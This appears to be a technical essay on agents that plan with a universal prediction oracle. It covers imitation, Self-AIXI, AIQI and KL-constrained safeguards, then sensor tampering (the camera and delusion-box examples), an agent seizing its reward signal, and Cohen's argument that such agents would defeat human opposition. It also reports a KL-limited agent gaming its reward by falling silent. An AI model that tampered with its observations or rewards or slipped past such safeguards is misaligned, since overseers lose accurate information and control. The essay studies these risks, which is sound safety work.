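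Huang and colleagues give a more cautious algorithm that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It accepts each draw with a probability that rises with its score, and a separate setting controls how strongly it favours high scores. Further draws then can't push the loss above a fixed bound. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it needs about 3,000 draws, up to constant and logarithmic factors. They also show that any algorithm that reaches the limit needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries, even when coverage is good.

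### Precision and information

Small errors in the oracle's answers accumulate over a long plan. If each of 100 conditional probabilities is 0.1% too high, their product is about 10% too high. The expected value of a 100-step plan can likewise be off by up to about 0.1 if u lies between 0 and 1 and each forecast misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability. An agent that wants an error of at most 0.01 should therefore ask for forecasts that misplace at most 0.01% of the probability.

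In the thought experiment, finer tolerances require longer answers but no extra queries. To get a forecast within 0.1% by dividing two string probabilities near 2^(−1000), the agent needs each to within about 2^(−1011). It can't avoid accumulated errors by asking for the probability of the whole future at once, because that figure also includes the probabilities of the agent's own actions. Rare disasters need special care because, with a tolerance of 0.001, the oracle may report a one-in-a-million disaster as impossible or as a thousand times more likely than it is.

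No method can distinguish more than 2^q options with q yes-or-no questions, because the answers can form at most 2^q different patterns. The example has about a million (2^20) fixed sequences of ten actions, so a method needs at least 20 answers to be sure of picking the right one. With 10 answers, the chance of picking it is at most about one in a thousand, if every sequence was initially equally likely to be right.

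This floor is low for an agent that plans again after each percept, as Kearns and colleagues suggest, because choosing one of four actions takes only two bits. One query can also return far more than one bit. A string query with a tolerance of 2^(−2000) returns up to about 2,000 bits, and a 10-step rollout of images contains ten million. Counting bits therefore can't rule out that a single well-chosen query is enough. One string query can settle a halting question, but no computable function bounds how long the agent then has to compute. A small number of queries therefore means little unless the agent's computing time is limited too.

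### Futures without an end

If the future is unlimited, the agent can plan only to a finite horizon H and accept a small loss. With a discount factor γ, everything beyond step H is worth at most γ^H of the maximum total. To bring this down to 1%, the agent has to look 44 steps ahead if γ = 0.9 and 459 steps if γ = 0.99. The work of testing a listed policy grows in proportion to H. With four actions available at each step, a search through every action sequence would already involve about 3 × 10^26 sequences at 44 steps.

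Wyeth's more general condition, that u be continuous, also guarantees a finite cutoff when the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. For any ε, there is some m such that two histories that agree for m steps differ in utility by at most ε. If the agent scores each m-step history by the utility of one arbitrary continuation, the best plan under these scores is within 2ε of the best plan overall. Continuity alone doesn't limit how large m can be. A utility function that depends mostly on what happens in a thousand years is continuous, but it requires an enormous m.

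### When to stop asking

In *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, Wang (2026) proves lower bounds that look like an answer to Wyeth's question. Wang counts tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for, and converts calls into tokens. If a goal is at least L actions away, and each call independently enables the next action with probability q, then reaching the goal with probability θ takes at least θL/q calls on average. With L = 10, q = 0.5 and θ = 0.9, the minimum average is 18 calls, and an average of 20 is enough to reach the goal for certain.

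The proof assumes that every action comes from a call to the oracle and that no call enables more than one step of progress. Neither assumption holds for Wyeth's agent, which can act without calling the oracle and might get all ten actions from one rollout. The bound also assumes that mistakes can't make the goal unreachable and that the environment is deterministic. The bound is correct for the system it describes, but it doesn't show how many queries a human with an oracle for ξ_U would need.

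Two of Wang's other results apply more closely. If the oracle remembers nothing, the agent has to resend the relevant history with each query. If every step adds 1,000 symbols, an agent building a 100-step rollout one step at a time must send about 5 million symbols, compared with 100,000 if the oracle remembered the history. Wang proves that this repetition is necessary when the right action depends on the history in an arbitrary way. In ordinary life a summary might be enough, though ξ_U's forecast from a summary can differ from its forecast from the full history.

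The other result concerns mistakes that can't be undone. If every route to the goal passes m points, each with at least a chance p of making the goal unreachable, then the chance of success is at most (1 − p)^m, whatever the budget. With p = 1% and 100 such points, this is about 37%. An agent can't remove this risk from the world, but it can reduce the risk from its own sampling with relatively few extra rollouts. By Hoeffding's formula, cutting the failure chance per decision from 1% to 0.01% takes 3,363 rollouts per policy for each decision, up from 2,442, and keeps the chance of any such failure in 100 decisions to at most 1%.

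If queries take money or time, the agent also has to decide when another one is worthwhile. Suppose two plans each succeed about half the time, success is worth £1,000, and the agent has run 200 rollouts of each. One plan leads by 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the lead is also 5 points. If the agent had no opinion beforehand, the chance that the leading plan is actually the worse one is about 16%, using a normal approximation. But if it is worse, it is probably only slightly worse, so learning for certain which plan is better would be worth only about £4. With a lead of 15 points, it would be worth about 2p.

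The agent may have cheaper sources than the oracle. Wang shows that if the sources succeed independently and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the best order is to try the source with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success first, then the next lowest, and so on. If the oracle costs 100 and always succeeds, and a language model costs 1 and succeeds 20% of the time, asking the language model first reduces the average cost from 100 to 81.

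The closer two plans are in value, the more queries the agent needs to tell them apart, and the less it loses by choosing the wrong one. If their values differ by 0.001, the agent would need about 12 million rollouts of each plan, by Hoeffding's formula, to be 99% sure which is better, and it would lose 0.001 by choosing the wrong one.

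## Can the agent let the oracle choose its actions or write it a better agent?

Expectimax needs so many queries because the agent has to try every action at every step. But ξ_U predicts actions as well as percepts, so the agent could use those predictions to help choose its actions. It could copy whoever acted before, ask what people did when things went well, improve on its own predicted behaviour, or ask for the code of a better agent.

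### Copying whoever acted before

The method that needs the fewest queries uses one per action. The agent asks the oracle for the probability of each possible next symbol, picks one at random with those probabilities and carries it out. This method doesn't use the utility function u, so the agent just imitates whatever produced the history. If the history records a poor chess player, the agent plays poor chess.

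Wyeth calls this scheme ridiculous. He presumes that it doesn't work by default, and lists proving this as an open problem. He also notes that developers build agents from language models this way, with some fine-tuning (further training towards the behaviour they want). Those agents are useful, but this is weak evidence that plain sampling works, because fine-tuning can supply the goal that plain sampling lacks.

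Plain sampling can fail even when the goal is only to imitate a person. The bound from dominance limits prediction errors only while the person is choosing the actions. Once the agent acts on its own draws, the history includes actions the person never chose, and ξ_U still predicts as if the person had chosen them. If an agent imitating a chess player blunders because of an unlucky draw, the history looks like a weaker player's, and ξ_U predicts more blunders.

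Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator has a correct model of the expert and the machine, but doesn't know which arm is best. Suppose it draws arm 3, a bad one, and wins nothing:

- The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other given arm, to a third (0.25/0.75).
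- The model also counts the pull as an expert's choice, which multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1).

So the odds double after a loss and rise 18-fold after a win. Either way, pulling an arm makes the imitator more confident that the arm is the right one. In two of three 20-pull runs, the imitator settled on a wrong arm. An imitator that didn't count its own pulls as evidence found the best arm in all three runs.

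The corrected method amounts to Thompson sampling. The agent randomly draws one hypothesis about the hidden facts, according to the hypotheses' current probabilities, and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. This requires access to the separate hypotheses, which the oracle doesn't give.

### Asking for a good result

The agent can bring in a goal by writing the result it wants before the actions. Suppose the history consists of past episodes, each recorded with its result first. The agent starts a new episode with a good result and lets the oracle fill in the actions, while the world supplies the percepts. Because this turns planning into prediction, the ten-step example that needed about 7 × 10^16 queries with expectimax now needs ten, and doubling the horizon only doubles the number of queries.

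If G is the good result, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action:

P(a | h, G) = P(a | h) · P(G | ha) / P(G | h)

The agent is more likely to take an action the more common it is in the history and the more often success follows it. If two actions are equally common, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 45%, the agent takes the better one only two thirds of the time. An action that nobody in the history takes remains unlikely, however good it is.

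A more serious fault is that the method can't tell luck from skill. Suppose the history records 1,000 walkers who each found a mushroom of a kind that is edible half the time. A hundred of them were experts who could tell by the smell, which the record leaves out, and who ate only the edible ones. Among the 900 novices, 90 ate the mushroom without knowing, and everyone else ate bread. (All the figures are made up.)

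| | Ate it and enjoyed it | Ate it and fell ill | Ate bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 experts | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 900 novices | 45 | 45 | 810 |

Suppose enjoying a mushroom is worth 3, eating bread 1 and falling ill −2. An agent that can't judge the smell should eat bread, because the mushroom is worth only 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average. But if the agent asks for the best result, the oracle answers "eat the mushroom" with near certainty, since all 95 walkers who got that result had eaten one. Of those 95, 45 were lucky and 50 could judge the smell, which the agent can't do.

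The agent might instead add "eat the mushroom" to the history and ask what happens next. Of the 140 walkers who ate one, 95 enjoyed it, so the oracle forecasts a 68% chance of a good meal. That makes the mushroom worth about 1.4, which is still more than bread. The agent has taken its own action as evidence that it is an expert.

Better records would fix only one of these errors. If the walkers had tossed coins to decide whether to eat, the forecast after eating would be the correct 50%, but everyone with the best result would still have eaten a mushroom. The less exceptional the result the agent asks for, the less the answer reflects what lucky people did. In the original records, 955 walkers got a result at least as good as bread, and only 10% of them had eaten the mushroom, so an agent that asked for "at least as good as bread" would usually eat bread.

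Ortega and colleagues explain the failure by noting that choosing a goal is itself an action. When the agent writes down the result, it has learned nothing about the mushroom, but the model updates as if it had. Their remedy for imitation is to train a model with an expert who knows the hidden facts, follows the agent's own episodes and shows at each step what they would have done. They also explain that recordings alone aren't enough in general, because the right correction depends on what the people in them knew. The same limit applies to a history given to the oracle, since it is only a recording.

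### Improving on one's own habits

The agent can avoid the luck problem by comparing the results each action leads to. It still has to assume something about its later actions, and the simplest assumption is that it will carry on as usual. It adds each available action to the history separately and asks for rollouts up to the horizon. Each rollout includes the agent's later actions as ξ_U predicts them, which fits this assumption. With four actions, an error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, Hoeffding's formula gives 1,337 rollouts per action, or 5,348 for the decision, however long the horizon.

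Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, turned this idea into an agent called Self-AIXI. It predicts percepts with a mixture of environments, as AIXI does, and its own actions with a mixture of policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h), over all policies π in the class

After the agent takes action a and receives percept e, each policy's weight changes according to how well the policy predicted the action:

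ω(π | hae) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

For each action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected discounted reward of taking it now and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest value, which is at least as good as following its predicted habits. ζ then learns from that choice, so the next comparison is based on slightly better habits. Over time, these small improvements can replace a search through the whole tree. Wyeth and Hutter note that Self-AIXI treats the agent and the environment as independent, so its actions are not evidence about the world.

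Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI tends to zero in every environment in the class. In experiments with small approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two. One of the proof's two important assumptions is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which is hard to arrange because that policy depends on the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a suitable class.

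The other assumption is about actions the agent doesn't take. In the two-day fishing problem, scouting for a shoal is worth 8.8 kg if the agent chooses well on the second day, and fishing near the shore on both days is worth 8 kg. Suppose the agent faces this problem repeatedly, has always fished near the shore, and predicts that it will fish there on the second day whatever it finds on the first. Scouting then seems to be worth only 4 kg, so the agent never scouts and never learns that it would go offshore if it found a shoal.

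Catt and colleagues exclude such traps with a condition they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, taking the worst available action must not leave the agent much further below the best achievable value than taking its own action would. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall can be at most about 11% larger. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

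*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the condition by making the agent occasionally act at random. The fishing agent then sometimes scouts, goes offshore when it finds a shoal, and learns that it does so. Its estimate for scouting rises to 8.8 kg and its habit changes. The paper proves that, with this addition, Self-AIXI eventually comes within some ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on how often it explores.

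Another agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts its return, meaning its discounted reward over the next H steps, from the history and the action. To train the predictor, AIQI inserts the actual return into the history after some of its past actions. Each return is known only H steps later, so it inserts returns at least H steps apart. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except when it occasionally acts at random.

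For a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum value, the theorem's conditions allow one random action in 1,000, returns over 66 steps rounded down to the nearest thousandth, and one inserted return every 104 steps. AIQI then eventually stays within that loss with probability one. AIXI has no such guarantee, because no deterministic agent can have it for losses below a quarter of the maximum. But AIQI never stops taking random actions, so if a single wrong action can be fatal and the chance to take it keeps coming up, AIQI will eventually take it. Catt and colleagues mention a similar result, that agents with the strongest guarantees are certain to die, when they explain why they aim for a weaker guarantee.

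AIQI needs few queries, but its guarantee doesn't carry over to ξ_U. If each possible return is a single symbol, AIQI needs one next-symbol query per available action, so an agent with four actions could choose between them with four queries, looking 66 steps ahead. The guarantee requires a predictor whose hypotheses include the true odds of each return given the agent's own behaviour, and ξ_U may have no such hypothesis, for the same reason as with joint AIXI. AIQI's mixture also differs from ξ_U in that it updates only on the returns, not on the actions.

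Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to learn good behaviour from someone else's history, even where AIXI would succeed. The returns in such a history depend on what that person did next, so AIQI picks the action that would be best if the same person took over afterwards. This is less of a problem for a human who consults the oracle about their own past, because the same person does take over. They can expect better decisions than their habits would produce, but the method may miss a good plan that needs several unfamiliar steps in a row.

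### Staying close to a trusted person

The closer Self-AIXI comes to AIXI, the more it poses the danger that made Wyeth reject attaching a reward-maximiser to the oracle. A common safeguard lets the agent maximise reward only while it stays close to what a trusted person would do, using ξ_U to model that person.

The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is the average, over actions drawn from the agent's policy, of the logarithm of their probability under that policy divided by their probability under the model. Conditioning the model on an event with probability q gives a policy whose KL divergence from the model is exactly log(1/q), or about 20 bits for behaviour to which the model gives one chance in a million. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that, for language models, the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence is the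 original model conditioned on success, where an output's chance of counting as a success rises exponentially with its reward. In that setting the model writes the whole output, so conditioning on success does not assume lucky percepts.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that the safeguard is weak when the model is a universal predictor. Suppose that trusted people took all the actions so far, and that some simple event E is now happening for the first time. The proof runs as follows:

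- Take any hypothesis ν about how the people behave. Build a variant ν′ that agrees with ν until E happens and from then on searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
- The program for ν′ is longer than the one for ν by some number of bits Δ. These cover the description of E, the utility function, a number that tells the search when to stop, and the code for the search.
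- Since E has never happened before, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions. The data can't favour ν, so ν′ still has at least 2^(−Δ) times its weight.
- The predictor therefore gives the near-optimal policy at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability after E, and an agent can follow that policy at a cost of at most about Δ bits.

Δ is the total over the agent's remaining life. If Δ is 300 bits (a made-up figure) and the agent takes a million actions, the average is 0.0003 bits per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation. More data about the people hardly helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

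The result can hold even if the trusted people would never do anything of the kind, because closeness to the model doesn't imply closeness to the people. Suppose they never take some action, but the model gives it a 1% chance. An agent that matches the model will take that action 1% of the time, so it has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral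 also predicted more silence once the conversation had gone quiet. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral's teacher above this one 89% of the time.

Ten nats correspond to odds of about one in 22,000, and even the agent with that limit often fell silent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one real teacher in 22,000 would say nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The experiment supports the claim that an agent held to a small limit in nats can still steer a predictor into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. The theorem's more alarming conclusion also requires that policies with nearly maximal reward be simple in general, which the experiment doesn't test.

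One proposed replacement is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that still has substantial weight. If the true hypothesis is among them, an action that the people would never take gets a probability of zero. The probabilities of the actions add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody knows how to approximate this predictor efficiently. The oracle doesn't provide it either, because the oracle gives only a weighted sum over hypotheses, and the minimum can't be computed from that sum.

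### Asking for the best program of n bits

According to Wyeth, Hutter has suggested that someone could in principle obtain the best agent with n bits of source code by querying an oracle for ξ_U. A predictor without goals could therefore supply a goal-directed agent.

The argument that such an answer has a reasonable probability requires a computable criterion, meaning a program C that gives every n-bit program a score in finite time. The best program then has a short description: "score all 2^n programs with C and print the one with the highest score". If n is a million and C takes 5,000 bits, this description is a little over 5,000 bits long, whereas a typical string of a million bits has no description much shorter than itself. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but running time does not affect the probabilities that ξ_U assigns.

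If the history already determines C and n, then, as in Cohen and colleagues' proof, every program that prints the history has a slightly longer variant that goes on to carry out the search and print the winner. The winner's conditional probability is therefore at least about 2^(−c), where c is the length of the addition and doesn't grow with the size of the winner. If c were 30 bits, this bound would be about one in a billion, compared with 2^(−1,000,000) for guessing a million bits at random. That may still be too low for an agent that has to find the answer by sampling.

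The criterion is also hard to state. Neither real-world performance nor expected reward under ξ^AI is a computable score, so the agent has to substitute something computable, such as results on a finite set of simulated tasks with a time limit. The search then picks whichever of 2^n programs scores highest on those tasks. If even a tiny fraction of the programs score well by exploiting a flaw in the tests, a search this large will find them, and one of them may win.

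ξ_U predicts how a record continues, and a record that states a criterion can also continue with many things other than the winner. The second-best program, the worst program, and the first program to pass some threshold all have descriptions about as short as the winner's, and so do countless continuations that aren't agents. The argument sets a minimum probability for the winner but gives no reason to expect it to be the most likely continuation. Wyeth lists as an open problem how to construct a history whose likely continuation is a competent agent, and suggests that anyone who succeeds might keep the details private.

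If the agent receives a program, it can run C on the program, provided C is fast enough, and see that the score is high. It can't confirm that the score is the highest unless it can rule out the other programs. A high score also doesn't show what the program will do outside the tests, because two programs can agree on every test and differ everywhere else.

Without an oracle, the corresponding search takes a known amount of computation. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes an algorithm, now called AIXItl, that does at least as well, in a certain sense, as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action. Each candidate program proposes an action and rates itself by estimating its future reward.

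- Before it starts, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs up to some length. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that provably never overrate themselves, meaning that their rating never exceeds their true expected reward under ξ^AI.
- At each step it runs every remaining program for t steps on the history so far.
- It then carries out the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.

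Nobody can compute expected reward under ξ^AI, but the proofs avoid this difficulty because a program may be able to prove a lower bound on a number without computing it. Each action still takes on the order of t·2^l steps. For programs of only l = 100 bits and t = one million steps each, that is about 10^36 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years per action, and every extra bit doubles the time. The agent must also search for proofs before it starts acting, which takes time exponential in their length.

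AIXItl's guarantee covers only programs that estimate their own future reward and have a short enough proof that they never overestimate it. AIXItl discards any program without such a proof, even one that would act excellently.

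## Would the agent get the outcomes it wants, or only observations that suggest them?

So far the utility function u has scored histories, which contain only the agent's actions and percepts. But people mostly care about the world itself. A doctor wants her patient to recover, and she values a picture of a recovered patient only as evidence of that.

Suppose the agent can observe a patient only through a camera, and u is 1 if the camera shows a healthy patient at the end and 0 otherwise. Plan A is a treatment that works with probability 0.6, and the camera shows the true result. Plan B tampers with the camera so that it shows a healthy patient with probability 0.99, while the patient stays ill. The oracle gives both probabilities correctly, so the agent values plan A at 0.6 and plan B at 0.99, and it picks B. More accurate forecasts would not correct this choice, because u depends only on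 what the camera shows.

The history also contains the agent's actions, so u could give 0 to every history in which the agent tampers with the camera. This works as long as someone recognises the tampering. They might miss it in a hundred-step plan found by search, where step 40 moves a cable and the picture freezes on an old frame.

Wyeth therefore asks whether an agent with the oracle would sometimes wirehead by accident. It might choose histories that are good in most environments but have a real chance of being bad in the true one. Comparing more plans raises this risk, as it does for any imperfect judge. If one plan in 1,000 happens to fool the camera, an agent that compares 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of including at least one such plan. The agent will often choose that plan, because few plans that don't fool the camera have a 0.99 predicted probability of success. Some hypotheses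 in ξ_U might also be deliberately misleading, but accidental wireheading can happen without them.

More sensors help, because if u also requires a good blood test a week later, a plan that fools only the camera loses most of its value. But all the readings may reach the agent through the same cable or screen, so one fault can corrupt them all. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, describes an agent that is rewarded when there is an apricot on a plate. Its designers meant putting a real apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to get the reward, but a capable enough agent can produce the same percept in other ways.

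### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this kind of tampering with a "delusion box". One part of each action goes to the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box runs on the world's output before the agent receives it. The agent can therefore give itself any percept it likes.

An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability of that, and let r be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent could earn honestly if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. The first is larger when

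p > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent uses the box once p exceeds about 71% for r = 0.6, or 91% for r = 0.9, if not sooner. An agent that has explored its surroundings can become more certain than that.

Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that wants to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, with each step of delay halving the goal's value. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the percepts takes three, the agent fakes them whenever p exceeds 1 in 128. An agent that wants to predict its percepts correctly uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself.

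These arguments are not complete proofs, but they do not depend on how the agent makes its forecasts, so giving these agents an exact oracle for ξ_U would not change their behaviour. The last agent differs from the others in its utility function. A doctor can't adopt that function, because she wants the patient to recover whether or not she learns anything.

### Rewards as messages

People could send the agent a reward whenever things go well, instead of writing down a utility function, and let it work out what the reward stands for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent can never separate the reward signal from what the signal stands for. If it gets a reward each time the patient recovers, the explanation could be that recovery is good or that the reward signal itself is good. Both explanations fit every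 reward sent for a real recovery. If the agent fakes a recovery and still gets the reward, only the second explanation fits. No observation can refute the second explanation, so the agent has a reason to take control of the signal.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, so it considers both explanations.
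- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
- Its prior is not heavily biased against the explanation in terms of the signal.
- An experiment to tell the two explanations apart is possible, and cheap according to both.
- If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. Here the achievement is control of the signal.
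- The agent can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind, planning over the long term, would kill everyone. The third assumption depends on the agent's experience. He grants that an agent that has only played chess would strongly favour the explanation "reward comes from winning", because the other explanation requires describing a whole world with a computer in it. An agent that works in the real world already has a model of that world, so the other explanation takes little extra description.

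Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent assigns the signal explanation a probability of one in a million, an experiment reduces its reward by 0.01 units, and control of the signal would add 0.1 units per step. The experiment is then worthwhile only if the agent plans more than 100,000 steps ahead. This is why Cohen considers short-sighted agents a plausible remedy, although he expects many developers to want long-term planners.

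A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement objects that the argument sets up the wrong problem. In practice, people use rewards to signal what behaviour they want, and they choose training methods for which the signal works. AIXI solves a problem in which nobody has to communicate through the reward, so it unsurprisingly ignores what people meant by it. The commenter adds that humans know their observations pass through eyes and ears, and still learn what other people want. The commenter therefore wants theorists to study assistance games, in which an agent tries to help a person whose wishes it doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues discuss assistance games, but the commenter thinks they model the human's signals too crudely and rely too much on an analogy with AIXI.

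A related doubt is whether trained systems try to maximise reward at all. Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, says that nobody can be sure they do so robustly, and mentions Alex Turner's objection that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Cohen replies with a thought experiment in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must find out what produces reward in each game and then do that, which amounts to maximising reward deliberately. This argument is convincing for the games, but it is less clear that a system with this ability would use it everywhere.

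The commenter's objection weakens the case that ordinary training leads to reward-seeking agents. It doesn't help the agent with the camera, because nobody is sending that agent a signal. The human already knows what she wants, and her problem is that the oracle forecasts only percepts.

### A simulator for each environment

Wyeth's proposed remedy is to let the utility function depend on the true environment μ as well as on the history, and to give the agent a separate simulator for each environment. If w_μ is the current weight of μ, the value of a policy π is

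V(π) = Σ_μ w_μ Σ_h μ(h | π) · u(h, μ)

In the camera example, u(h, μ) is 1 if the patient inside μ recovers, whatever the camera shows. Plan A is still worth 0.6, but plan B is now worth 0, so the ranking reverses.

The formula also covers cases where the agent doesn't know what a plan does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that plan B is a real treatment that works with probability 0.99, and a 95% chance that it only affects the camera. Either way, the camera shows a healthy patient 99% of the time, so the oracle's forecast of the picture is the same. With the simulators, plan B is worth 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05. Plan B would beat plan A only if it had more than a 61% chance of being a real treatment.

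In principle, a utility function on histories could give the same answers. It would score each history h by the average of u(h, μ) over environments μ, weighted by each environment's probability given h. In the example, the history "plan B, then a picture of a healthy patient" would score 0.05. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses the same conversion for rewards that the agent can't perceive, and points out that the conversion leaves expected utility unchanged. But computing the average requires each environment's individual weight, and the oracle returns only the total.

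An oracle that returned each rollout together with the program that produced it could supply what is missing. The agent could then run each program, look up what happened to the patient and average the results. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would need the same number of rollouts as before, a few thousand per policy.

Wyeth presumes that an agent with simulators would do better and lists the proof as an open problem. It is easy to show that the policy with the highest V is at least as good as any other policy when averaged over environments with the weights w_μ, including every policy chosen by its percepts alone. The hard part is to show that an agent that can't compute the maximum has an advantage in the one environment it is actually in.

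### Finding the patient in the program

The simulators are useful only if someone can tell from a program's state whether the patient has recovered. The programs that carry the most weight in ξ_U are short, but they need not be readable. One might simulate particles from the beginning of the universe, with the patient as a pattern among them. Another might produce the camera's pictures by a shortcut, with nothing in its memory that corresponds to a patient.

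Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests writing the utility function as a description that the agent matches to part of its learned model. His example is a small world with three hidden on-off variables. The agent observes two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both observations with any values, so it has a simple delusion box. The designer describes the target as "the variable that is not observed", and the agent finds it after learning how the three variables affect one another.

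Hibbard proves that this agent does not tamper with its observations. The world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern at each step, so an agent that blinds itself gradually loses track of the hidden variable. After 69 steps, the chance that it has missed at least one departure is about one half. The incentive to keep observing disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with a correct model can track the variable without observing it.

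The example works because exactly one variable fits the description. If none fits, or several do, the agent can fail. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, such as the name, address and photographs of a person whose health matters. That seems reasonable if the model is built from recognisable objects, but much less so if it is an arbitrary short program. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer because their model is wrong.

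Alignment researchers call a similar problem eliciting latent knowledge. A trained predictor may contain the information that the patient is still ill while it predicts a picture of a healthy one, and its users want to extract that information. If they train a reporter on cases where they know the truth, it could learn to report what happened to the patient, or to report what a person looking at the evidence would conclude. The two rules fit those cases equally well and differ only when the evidence misleads people, which is when the users most need the first one.

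An agent with the oracle would have the same problem if it asked by giving examples, as it could with Go positions. Given a list of past cases, each with the camera's record followed by a doctor's verdict, the oracle would predict what the doctor would write about plan B. If the doctors made errors in some of those cases that a short program can predict, each error would reduce the weight of the rule about the patients' true health. Cohen makes a similar point about agents that learn from people's ratings of imagined histories. If a plan secretly launches other agents that keep the observations looking normal, the person rating it can't know that it should get a low rating.

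Researchers can study a trained network's internal states, but the oracle returns only numbers or samples. The agent therefore has less to examine than a network's users do, unless it also gets the simulators.

### Events that leave no trace in the percepts

Wyeth also doubts that u(h, μ) can express everything people care about. Some random events inside μ may affect other conscious beings without affecting the agent's percepts. Suppose a coin toss inside the program decides whether the patient relapses after leaving the hospital, and the agent never hears of him again. Then the history and the program together don't determine whether he relapsed.

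Hibbard's formula deals with this case. It scores complete runs of the program, including its internal states z, and averages over the runs that are compatible with the history:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here q is the program the agent uses as its model. The score depends on q itself, so it can't be calculated from the probabilities q gives to percepts. One program might keep simulating the patient after he leaves the camera's view, and another might delete him. If the two programs produce the same percepts with the same probabilities, they count as the same environment in Hutter's mixture. No evidence can change their relative weights, which depend on their lengths and so on the choice of universal machine.

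*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* first gives an example in which the reward depends on a difference that no experiment could reveal. One of two actions is always the right one, but the agent gets the same percepts whichever it takes, so it can never learn which is better, even though nothing it does is irreversible. The remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on differences some experiment could reveal. A woman in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa may never see the result, but her goal is allowed because someone could measure it. The rule excludes rewards for the welfare of a being whose existence makes no difference to any observation.

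For every reward of this kind that meets some conditions on continuity and on how it treats probabilities, there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The agent doesn't always have to run the experiment, and sometimes it shouldn't. For example, levers in a closed box might shape scrap metal into paperclips, and opening the shutter to look would ruin them. With such a reward, plan B fails, because a blood test would show that the patient is ill even if the agent never orders one. But a plan would count as a success if it made every possible later experiment wrongly indicate that it had worked.

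### Scoring only the histories people can judge

People can't judge every possible history, and a wrong score may be worse than none. Wyeth therefore suggests a partial utility function, which scores only the histories people can evaluate with confidence. He asks for either a version of AIXI that maximises such a function or a proof that the idea is incoherent, and he thinks the proof is more likely.

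The difficulty is that expected utility needs a score for everything that might happen. Suppose people could judge the result of plan C with probability 70%, and the results they could judge would score 0.8 on average. For plan D the figures are 99% and 0.6. The choice between the plans depends on what the agent does with the rest:

| Treatment of histories nobody can judge | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|
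| Leave them out of the average | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score them 0, the worst value | 0.56 | 0.594 |
| Score them 1, the best value | 0.86 | 0.604 |

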